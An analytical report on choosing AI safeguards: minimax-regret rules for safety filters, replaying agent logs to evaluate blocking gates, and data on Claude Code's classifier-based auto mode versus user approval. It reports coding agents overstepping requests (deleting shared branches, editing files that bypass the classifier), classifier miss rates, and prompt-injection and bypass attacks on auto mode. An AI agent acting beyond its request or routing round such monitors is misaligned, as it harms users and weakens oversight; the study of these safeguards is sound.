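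To see why, suppose a second rule dominated the first. When the effect on volunteers is close to zero, the effect after launch could be positive or negative. If the second rule gives the filter to more users on average than the first, it does worse when the effect after launch is negative. If it gives the filter to fewer, it does worse when that effect is positive. The second rule must therefore give the filter to the same average share of users as the first for every volunteer effect close to zero. With normally distributed errors, this is possible only if the two rules are identical.

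Maximin has the opposite problem, because it ignores the data and keeps the old filter, as it did for the company's pilot.

Minimax regret does rule out most options, but once $k$ exceeds 1.25 standard errors, it leaves infinitely many. Besides Stoye's rule, Montiel Olea and colleagues found one that increases the share in a straight line. Nobody gets the new filter if the estimate is below $-\rho$, and everyone gets it if the estimate is above $\rho$. In between, the share is

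$$\frac{Y+\rho}{2\rho}, \quad \text{where} \quad \rho = k\left[1-2\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)\right].$$

Any mixture of the two rules is also a minimax-regret rule. Any minimax-regret rule whose share never falls as the estimate rises must split users for some trial results. A company could in principle replace an explicit coin toss with an irrelevant detail, such as the last digit of the estimate, but the choice would still effectively be random.

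Among a broad class of rules that includes all the known solutions, the straight-line rule splits users over the narrowest range of results. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend it to a planner who wants to minimize maximum regret but would rather not split users. It is also easier to explain, since it never splits users when the estimated range lies entirely above or below zero. With a very large trial, the rule amounts to applying the formula $U/(U-L)$ to the estimated range. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) likewise recommends putting estimated bounds into the formula for a known range when sampling error is negligible.

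### Comparing the rules

The table shows how many users would get the new filter under four rules if $k$ is 5 points and the standard error is 2 points. A threshold rule follows the sign of the estimate.

| Estimated gain | Estimated range after launch | Threshold rule | Straight-line rule | Stoye's rule | Mean square regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −4 to 6 | 100% | 60% | 61% | 60% |
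| 3 points | −2 to 8 | 100% | 80% | 81% | 76% |
| 5 points | 0 to 10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| 7 points | 2 to 12 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |

The straight-line rule and Stoye's rule have the same largest regret, 2.5 points, but differ in less extreme cases. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare them by profiled regret. For each true effect in the trial, they find the worst effect after launch that is consistent with it and calculate the regret.

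Suppose the true effect on the volunteers is 8 points, so the effect after launch is between 3 and 13. The profiled regret is about 0.07 points for the straight-line rule and 0.29 for Stoye's rule, which too often leaves some users on the old filter. With these values of $k$ and $\sigma$, the straight-line rule is better for every trial effect except zero, where the two rules are equal. Profiled regret also rules out tossing a fair coin for every user regardless of the trial result, which the dominance criterion could not rule out. However, Montiel Olea and colleagues leave the researcher to decide what to hold fixed.

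The threshold rule has a largest regret of 2.8 points in this example, 11% above the minimum. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2026) calculates that refusing to split raises the largest regret by at most 5% when $k$ is twice the standard error and 59% when $k$ is ten times the standard error, and never doubles it. For a trial of ordinary size, a company that dislikes splitting can follow the sign of the estimate with little extra risk.

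The last column uses mean square regret, a criterion that also penalises results that depend heavily on luck. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, show that this criterion always splits users, however small $k$ is. The split moves towards 50% as $k$ grows. With an estimated gain of one standard error, 92% of users would get the new filter if the trial had full validity, but only 68% if $k$ were 5 points. Someone who finds it hard to justify splitting users has little reason to adopt this criterion.

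A Bayesian with a single prior never needs to split users between the options. Ishihara and Kitagawa show that the best choice is to launch for everyone if the expected effect after launch, given the trial data, is positive. But the trial can't correct mistaken beliefs about how volunteers differ from other users.

Robust Bayes methods use many priors. One version fixes a prior for the effect in the trial but allows any belief about the effect after launch that stays within the range. It then chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case average regret. Under some conditions, this is the same as minimising profiled regret averaged over the prior for the trial effect. This version seems a good compromise for a company that has tested many filters but has rarely checked how its results carried over to other users.

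Montiel Olea and colleagues say in the 2024 version of their paper that they are not advocating minimax regret or any other single criterion. That caution is reasonable, since the shares recommended by the rules in the table differ by up to 40 percentage points. The differences are largest when the estimate is close to zero. A company with such a result should probably report how much the rules differ instead of presenting one share as the answer.

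The same results apply to usage data, with $k$ as a limit on the bias from hidden differences between users. A conventional sensitivity analysis calculates how large the bias must be before the effect could be zero. For an estimated gain of 1 point, that threshold is 1 point. Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate how large the possible bias must be before the company should start splitting users. If the standard error is 2 points, their threshold is 2.6 points, because sampling error already provides some of the hedge. If the estimated gain is 5 points instead, the two thresholds are almost equal.

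### Combining several trials

A company often has several trials, none of them on exactly the users who will get the filter. The usual way to combine them is to weight each trial by its precision, so a large trial on very different users can outweigh a small trial on similar ones.

Ishihara and Kitagawa choose the weights to suit the decision instead. The planner sets a limit on how much each trial's true effect could differ from the effect in the target population. For any set of weights $w$ that add up to one, let $s(w)$ be the standard error of the weighted average and $b(w)$ its largest possible bias. If the planner adopts the new option whenever the weighted average is positive, the largest regret is

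$$s(w)\,\eta\!\left(\frac{b(w)}{s(w)}\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \eta(x)=\max_{t\ge 0}\, t\,\Phi(x-t).$$

The best weights make this as small as possible. If there is no bias, $\eta(0)$ is 0.17, the figure from the ordinary two-arm trial.

Suppose the company has tested its filter on 10,000 volunteers and on 400 people chosen to resemble its users. The standard error is 1 point in the volunteer trial and 5 points in the smaller one. The company assumes that the effect after launch is within 3 points of the effect on the volunteers and within 1 point of the effect in the smaller trial.

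| Weights | Weight on the small trial | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Based on precision alone | 4% | 1.7 points |
| Small trial only | 100% | 1.1 points |
| Minimax regret | 65% | 1.04 points |

If the filter appeared to help by 2 points in the small trial and to harm by 1 point in the large one, the company would reject it using the precision weights and adopt it using the minimax-regret weights. The choice depends on the limits of 1 and 3 points, so the company needs to explain where those limits came from.

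Standard methods for combining studies can have a much higher maximum regret than necessary. In one of Ishihara and Kitagawa's simulations, with 30 studies, a common Bayesian method had more than twice the smallest possible maximum regret, and a method designed to estimate the effect accurately exceeded the minimum by 41%. When the studies could differ only slightly from the target, both did about as well as the method that minimises maximum regret. Ishihara and Kitagawa also applied their method to 14 randomised trials of job programmes from eight countries, to decide whether Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru should adopt such a programme.

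The theory becomes less appealing when the closest trial is very precise compared with its possible bias, because the minimax-regret rules that Montiel Olea and colleagues derive then use only that trial. In their numerical example, the closest country is at a distance of 7.5 with a standard error of 3.9, and the next is at 7.9 with a standard error of 2.4. The rule ignores the second country, although it is nearly as similar and its estimate is more precise. Few people would accept ignoring it if the two results pointed in opposite directions.

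With very large trials, a company can combine the ranges directly. If three trials imply that the effect after launch is between 4 and 7 points, between 2 and 6, and between 5 and 10, the effect must be between 5 and 6. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes, for a similar case, that the trial with the narrowest range may contribute nothing. The first trial contributes nothing here because the other two already limit the effect to between 5 and 6. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumed limits is wrong.

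A company still planning its trials can choose whom to test. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, study how to choose a site for an experiment whose results will guide policy elsewhere. Choosing the site completely at random does not usually come close to minimising the worst-case loss. If one site is the closest match to every place where the policy might apply, their method chooses it almost every time.

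One algorithm can compare decision rules even when no formula for the best one exists. It starts with an equal mixture of the rules on a list and finds the state of nature in which that mixture does worst. It then reduces the weight on rules that do badly in that state, and repeats. Averaging the mixtures from all the rounds gives a result within a chosen distance of the best possible. For ten rules with losses between 0 and 1, about 46,000 rounds guarantee a result within 0.01.

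### Is it fair to randomise a safeguard?

Suppose the company gives strict mode to 41% of its users, and someone in light mode gets a harmful answer that strict mode would have blocked. The company would have to explain that it chose that person's mode at random.

The company could reply that it didn't know which mode was safer, that everyone had the same chance of getting each, and that putting everyone in one mode might have harmed more people. This is a serious argument, but diversification mainly protects the company's overall results. Each user has only one mode and is fully exposed to its faults. Lotteries are easiest to defend when there isn't enough of something for everyone, and a software company can usually give all its users the same safeguard.

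Ishihara and Kitagawa give equal treatment and ease of administration as reasons to prefer rules without randomisation. Requiring equal treatment raises the largest regret from 0.24 to 0.41 in the example with a known range, and from 2.5 to 2.8 points in the volunteer trial. It seems reasonable to accept the second increase, but the first is much harder to justify.

The case for randomising is stronger if the company uses the split to learn. With 2,000 users, randomly assigning 41% to strict mode would produce an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points, instead of a range 100 points wide. Even with only 10% of the users in strict mode, the standard error would be less than 4 points, so learning doesn't require this particular split. Once the company has its answer, learning no longer justifies the split, though diversification alone would justify keeping it indefinitely.

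The formulas also assume that one user's safeguard doesn't affect anyone else. This is plausible for a filter that protects users from bad medical advice, but not for one that stops them from getting help with poisoning someone. If 59% of accounts have the light filter, a person who opens three accounts has a 93% chance of getting it on at least one. Potential victims would then have little more protection than if everyone had the light filter. A company shouldn't hedge by randomising a safeguard that protects third parties from determined users.

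When a safeguard protects the users themselves, the company can make a split fairer by telling users about it and letting them switch modes. It could also rotate the modes so that everyone spends some weeks in each. This would spread the risk more equally and let the company compare each person's results in the two modes, though habits formed in one could carry over to the other. Neither measure would justify including an option the company has good reason to think unsafe, because the argument for splitting depends on not knowing which option is better.

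## What can the logs of one safeguard say about another?

Companies often want to replace a safeguard with one that has never run. Overlap then fails for every kind of user. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the worst-case bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes, but that doesn't help if nobody has had the new safeguard.

A detailed log can still show what the new safeguard would have decided at each point. *agent-risk*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, examines how much we can learn from this about AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software.

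Suppose a company runs an agent that fixes code. Before each command runs, a second AI model scores how risky it looks, from 0 to 1, and a safeguard called a gate uses the score to decide whether the command runs. The current gate lets every command through, and the company is considering a stricter one that blocks commands scoring above a threshold. The stricter gate could be a stopping gate, which ends the episode (one attempt at a task) at the first blocked command, or a retry gate, which lets the agent try something else.

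### Three kinds of episode

To replay an episode, the company applies the new gate to the recorded scores, step by step, until the new gate would have acted differently from the old one. Zhao and colleagues use a toy episode with four steps, scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30.

A gate with a threshold of 0.98 would have let all four commands through, so the episode would have gone exactly as the log shows, including any harm.

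A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would have ended the episode at the third step. The log records what happened before then, but it contains no stops, so the company has to state how it values a stop. Zhao and colleagues count the task as failed, include any harm already done and assume no further harm.

A retry gate with the same threshold would have refused the third command, and the agent would have carried on. The log can't show what the agent would have done next, because the agent has never had a command refused.

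The share of harmful episodes under the new gate is therefore

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, gates agree}) + P(\text{harm before a stop}) + P(\text{harm, agent carries on after a refusal}).$$

A good log gives the first two terms. The third is zero for a stopping gate, so replaying the log can give a complete answer. In one test, replaying 1,000 logged episodes predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes under a stopping gate, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live runs. The difference was within the 3-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance, but that margin is wide for rates this low.

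The prediction also depends on the declared value of a stop. The gate would have stopped 372 of the 1,000 episodes before any harm occurred. Suppose harm still followed a stop with probability $p$, for instance because someone made a mistake finishing the task by hand. The share of harmful episodes would then be $0.039 + 0.372p$, which exceeds 10% once $p$ is above about 16%.

Replay works best when the logs come from a more permissive gate than the one being tested. If the old gate stopped an episode, the log doesn't record what would have happened under a looser gate. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise companies to log under the most permissive gate that is safe.

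### Why the log must record when harm occurred

Suppose the toy episode was harmful. The stopping gate would have prevented the harm if it came at the fourth step, but would have acted too late if it came at the second. A log that records only whether an episode was harmful would be the same in both cases.

If the log doesn't record when harm occurred, the company has to assume the worst and count harm that the gate might have prevented. In a set of 300 episodes, 12 counted against the stopping gate when the log recorded the timing of harm, compared with 37 when it didn't. The highest level of harm consistent with the data, at 95% confidence, rose from 6.4% to 15.9%. With 1,000 episodes, it rose from 5.1% to 11.1%. A larger log reduces sampling error, but it still doesn't show whether harm came before or after the stop.

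A company can sometimes recover the timing later. In a second test, where agents changed airline bookings, the log kept every action and a fixed program could check each one against the airline's rules. Rerunning the program gave the timing for all 1,200 episodes.

The log must also be complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that, by default, an agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. If two possible histories would leave the same records, and a claim is true in one but false in the other, the only sound verdict on the claim is "undecidable". A separate system that records each action would let an auditor check the log for missing entries.

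### After a refusal

Retry gates are harder to assess. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that two systems can produce identical logs when nothing is blocked but behave differently after a first block, so more logs without blocks would not tell them apart. In Ray's example, one system ends safely after the block and the other proposes a new violation.

Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates using 7,200 logged episodes in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Harm meant breaking a written rule, such as a ban on using the network. They would approve a gate only if they had 95% confidence that at most 25% of episodes would be harmful, and the same confidence that the agent would complete at least 37% of its tasks.

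For gate 2, the log contains about 720 episodes in which harm occurred before the first block or with no block at all. These count as harmful whatever the agent would have done after a refusal, so the share of harmful episodes is at least 10.0%. In about 2,530 other episodes, the outcome depends on what the agent would have done next. If all of them had turned harmful, the share would have been 45.1%.

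To narrow this range, the researchers used copies of the sandbox that they had saved before every high-scoring step. They restored the copy from just before each episode's first block, refused the command and let the agent continue. They did not need to rerun the episodes that neither gate would have changed.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would block a command | 14% | 41% |
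| Harmful episodes, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harmful episodes, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful episodes, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | Undecided | Undecided |
| Decision from the log and reruns | Reject | Approve |
| Decision from live runs | Reject | Approve |

The company could have made the wrong decisions if it had treated each refusal as the end of the episode. Its estimate of harm would have been at the bottom of each range. If it had taken these estimates at face value, it would have approved gate 1, and it would have rejected gate 2 because the agent would have appeared to complete only 33.4% of its tasks.

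Showing that a safeguard keeps harm below a fixed ceiling takes more evidence than choosing between two options. Without a gate, 34.5% of episodes were harmful. The log is consistent with gate 2 lowering that figure by up to 24 points or raising it by up to 11. A company that cared only about harm, and had to choose between gate 2 and no gate, could have used minimax regret to choose gate 2 without any reruns, because its largest possible regret was 11 points, compared with 24 for no gate. Zhao and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it ignores the tasks that the gate prevents the agent from finishing.

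### How many reruns a decision needs

The company can calculate how harmful the open episodes would have to be to push gate 2 over the ceiling. The log already counts 10.0% of episodes as harmful and leaves 35.1% open. The total reaches 25% if harm occurs in

$$\frac{0.25-0.100}{0.351} \approx 43\%$$

of the open episodes. In the reruns, it occurred in about 17% of them. These rates are far enough apart for a small sample to distinguish them.

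Zhao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average number of reruns. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of approving a gate that exceeds the ceiling, and at least a 90% chance of approving gate 2. It then needs at least

$$\frac{\text{kl}(0.90,\,0.05)}{\text{kl}(0.17,\,0.43)} \approx 15, \quad \text{where} \quad \text{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The function kl measures how easily data can distinguish a rate of $a$ from a rate of $b$. A live test that ignored the log would need at least 95 episodes by the same formula. Both figures cover only harm, and the first assumes that the shares from the log are exact. Testing a gate closer to the ceiling would take many more runs.

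In the full test, reruns for both gates took 31,706 calls to the agent, or 15% of the calls used to run both gates live. The researchers calculated afterwards that a smaller live test would usually have reached the same two decisions with about twice as many calls as the reruns. But producing the log had taken another 102,779 calls. If the company had needed to create the log, the smaller live test would have used less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. Reruns therefore take fewer calls than the smaller live test only when the log already exists, although they also avoid exposing users to an untested gate.

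Reruns are useful only if the agent behaves in a restored sandbox as it would have live. For gate 2, certification would remain possible with enough runs as long as restoration changed the chance of harm in the open episodes by less than 26 points, the gap between 17% and 43%. The actual errors seem to have been much smaller. Across four comparisons, the overall share of harmful episodes was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher live than predicted. Because the errors all went in the same direction, the reruns may slightly understate harm.

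The starting point also affects the results. In another test, one agent began a task and a second agent took over. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs in the real sequence, about 11.8% when researchers started it from a saved copy of the first agent's work, and 17.8% when they started it in a clean workspace.

A company that wants to restore episodes partway through has to plan for it before collecting the log. In an earlier experiment, before the researchers had a system for saving copies, all ten attempts to do this failed their checks. The main test saved 16,456 copies, which took up 441 gigabytes. 6,332 copies, taking up 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to assess harm under any threshold gate in the range of interest.

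The saving comes from keeping copies only at points where a gate could block something for the first time. In the toy episode, the last command, scored 0.30, could not be the first one that any threshold gate blocks, because a gate strict enough to block it would already have blocked the earlier command scored 0.97.

Other tools can reduce the work or replace the saved copies. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that replays a recorded run and executes only selected parts live. The software reports an error if the new run makes more or fewer of the replayed calls than the recording contains. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a model on logs to simulate new runs, so the estimate depends on the simulator's quality.

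### When something else changes

Replay assumes that only the gate changes. Users must bring the same mix of tasks, and the agent and its tools must work as before. Even a change in the low-level software that runs the model can matter. With the same recorded inputs and random seeds, the same model reproduced 99 of 99 logged episodes before such a change and only two afterward. The average level of harm may still be similar, but the company can no longer match episodes one by one.

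Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the new gate. In a test with 400 tasks, an unannounced stopping gate ended 153 episodes. When the researchers mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the gate ended 181. Harm occurred in ten episodes either way. The extra text might have changed the agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to the gate, but the company would still need new runs before relying on the old log.

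The tests used only sandboxed coding tasks and simulated airline customers, with cooperative agents from a single family of open-weight models. An automatic checker determined what counted as harm. Results could differ for agents that handle real money or work with people who change their requests.

The company also chooses the definition of loss, the value of a stop and the margin of error, and could choose them to favour approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend declaring these choices before seeing the results, which prevents later adjustments. But the company could still set a lenient ceiling from the start, so a regulator or insurer that relies on the analysis should help set it.

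### Old logs and a new model

Replacing the agent's model is a much larger change than adding a gate. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and seeds, it reproduced none of the 99 logged episodes, so replay alone gave no estimate of the new model's harm.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly runs diverge by pausing coding agents partway through a task, restoring the environment and letting either the same model or a different one continue. When the model changed early in the task, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched the new run. Even when the same model continued, more than 90% of the restarted runs diverged from the original on one serving setup, and about half did on another.

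Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether the agent would succeed after a switch. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. The pilot was small and the original agents solved at most 3% of tasks, so it is better evidence of how runs diverge than of how often such predictions fail.

Old evidence transfers better when the company needs to predict only one reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and generated the next reply with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. They compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

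When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for that test. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

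In its worst error, the method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. When they removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold, so the old conversations were a reasonable guide to the new ones.

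That could change if a new model attracts different users or gains new tools. The method can also miss harms too rare to appear in the sampled conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method alongside other checks in its safety review before a release.

The chatbot company could compare its filters the same way, by taking recorded conversations up to a user's message and generating the next reply under each filter. It could then estimate how often each filter blocks a legitimate question or lets a harmful answer through. It would still need a trial with real users to learn what they do after a refusal.

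## Should a person or a classifier approve a coding agent's actions?

The gates in those coding tests used an AI model's risk score to decide which commands could run. Most coding agents have asked the user instead. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, from approval by the user to approval by a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. Anthropic published more data about this choice than developers usually do about a safeguard, but the data come from studies that have very different designs and don't all measure the same thing.

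### The options

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most commands and file changes and waits for the user's approval. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Users can also turn the checks off, but Anthropic's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends this only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

The classifier is mainly meant to stop an agent from doing more than the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of the code). The agent tried to delete matching branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

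Auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without consulting the classifier. The classifier checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first is fast and errs towards blocking, and the slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting approval prompts again.

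Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It later announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who had already set their own default kept it unless they accepted a prompt to switch.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

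For the main test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

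The testers caught 143 of the commands and the classifier caught 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
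| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0%. The testers would have added so little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

The classifier's lead of 75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% would be less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests, but the gap would still be very large.

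It is less clear how well the test represents real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. The dangerous command was also unrelated to their task, which probably helped the classifier, since it checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. In real use, an agent that goes too far usually does something related to the task, such as deleting the wrong branches.

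Other evidence suggests that people approve many prompts without much thought. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did so more often than the rest.

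Even a user who reads each approval prompt carefully may miss a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

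Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requested actions were safe.

### A test where people did better

Reviewers in an independent study were much more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved each action by hand, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third wrote standing rules such as "always ask before spending money".

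Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, versus about 54% for automatic review and 40% for the standing rules. With fewer than 40 people in a typical group, the six-point gap between the first two could easily be due to chance. But the study shows no sign of the huge advantage that Anthropic's classifier had over its testers.

The people in Yan's study had reason to pay attention. They had practised on eight examples and then saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for actions the user had not requested. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. Coding is probably more like the Anthropic test, so its 13.6% catch rate seems a better guide to manual approval in Claude Code than 60%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found from interviews and a survey that developers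 look more or less closely depending on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. A single catch rate therefore can't describe all users.

### What the usage data add

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

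Users chose their own mode, so selection bias could explain some of the difference. Some developers switch to manual review for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), for example, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who mostly uses auto mode but checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore include more tasks where a mistake could be severe, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

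Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead because the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions. Then 0.063% of all manual sessions contain detected severe harm, compared with 0.072% of all auto sessions, so auto mode is slightly worse. The two percentages would be equal if the systems flagged auto sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. A difference that large is possible, since Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the old default, and a longer session has more opportunities to go wrong. The comparison would also be misleading if the systems flag sessions in which the classifier blocked something, because many of those would contain no harm.

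Among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but the developers who switched first may already have been the most active. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Fewer interruptions should save some time, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

Giving new users a randomised default would have avoided most of these problems, but Anthropic reports no such trial.

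### Five different miss rates

The classifier's published miss rates run from 6% to 81%, mostly because each test used a different kind of dangerous action.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, 2026 | Artificial attacks designed to fool the classifier | 12%, then 7% after changes |
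| Anthropic, August | 1,053 commands inserted into testers' prompts | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions by agents that went too far | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Unauthorised actions on ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 81% |

The 52 real actions are the most relevant to everyday use, but with so few, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. They come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often. It also can't be used to tell whether people or the classifier catch more, because people had already caught many of the actions in it.

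In the same month, Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The classifier blocked 0.4% of them.

The 81% comes from an independent stress test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete stored files, restart services or remove branches. Each request had a clear goal but left open exactly which items the agent could act on or how risky the change was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. The published rates imply that 142 of these were unauthorised and that auto mode stopped 27 of those 142.

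Much of the problem arose because many of the actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the project file that recorded the state of a job or service, and auto mode allows such edits without sending them to the classifier. These edits made up 37% of all actions. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. It often detected bulk deletions but rarely stopped the agent from deleting one specific branch that belonged to a colleague.

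Ji and colleagues caution that their results don't apply to ordinary use. More than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, far more than in normal work. The test also had no human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. They might have, because a request that is ambiguous to a classifier may be clear to the person who wrote it. Manual mode would also have shown reviewers the file edits that auto mode let through.

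A company that wants a single miss rate for its own users has to estimate how often each kind of dangerous action occurs. If a fifth of dangerous actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled the testers' commands, the classifier would miss about 25% of them all.

The wording of a request also affects how often agents act dangerously in the first place. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned off permission checks and gave agents harmless tasks that contained opportunities to go too far. On one set of tasks, Claude Code never went too far when the request stated what it was allowed to change, but it did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

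### Hidden instructions

Agents can also do harm when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent tests, so the estimate should rest on the 72 scenarios. Zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar attacks.

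The test also shows little about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the checks off. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The result is better evidence that the models themselves resist this kind of attack.

Real attackers can also keep adjusting an attack until it works. Later that month, the software developer Simon Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a security researcher had found an attack on auto mode. The researcher said it worked 80% of the time.

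### The cost of each mistake

To choose between the options, we need to weigh the interruptions, false blocks and harm that each one causes. Let $P$ be the cost of one prompt, $F$ the cost of a false block and $H$ the cost of a dangerous action that runs. Let $d$ be the share of actions that are dangerous. If dangerous actions are rare, the average cost per action is roughly

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no checks:} \quad & dH \\
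\text{average tester:} \quad & P + 0.864\,dH \\
\text{classifier:} \quad & 0.004\,F + 0.110\,dH.
\end{aligned}$$

This assumes that people never refuse a safe action, which favours manual review. The classifier is better than the average tester if

$$P + 0.754\,dH > 0.004\,F.$$

The classifier is always better than the tester if a false block does less harm than 250 prompts. A false block usually does much less harm than that, because the agent tries another approach. Even if a false block did as much harm as 1,000 prompts and one action in 1,000 was dangerous, the tester would be better only if a dangerous action did less harm than about four false blocks.

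(The 0.4% counts all of the agent's actions, including some that would never have led to a prompt. If only one action in four would have done so, the limit falls from 250 prompts to about 62.)

The table shows an example with 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. A prompt is assumed to take 10 seconds of the user's time, and a false block 100 seconds. Harm is measured in hours of work needed to repair the damage. The careful reviewer is a hypothetical person who catches 99% of dangerous actions.

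| Who approves | Total cost if the harm is 10 hours | Total cost if the harm is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 hours | 100.0 hours |
| Average tester | 11.4 | 89.2 |
| Classifier | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| Classifier and average tester | 3.9 | 13.3 |
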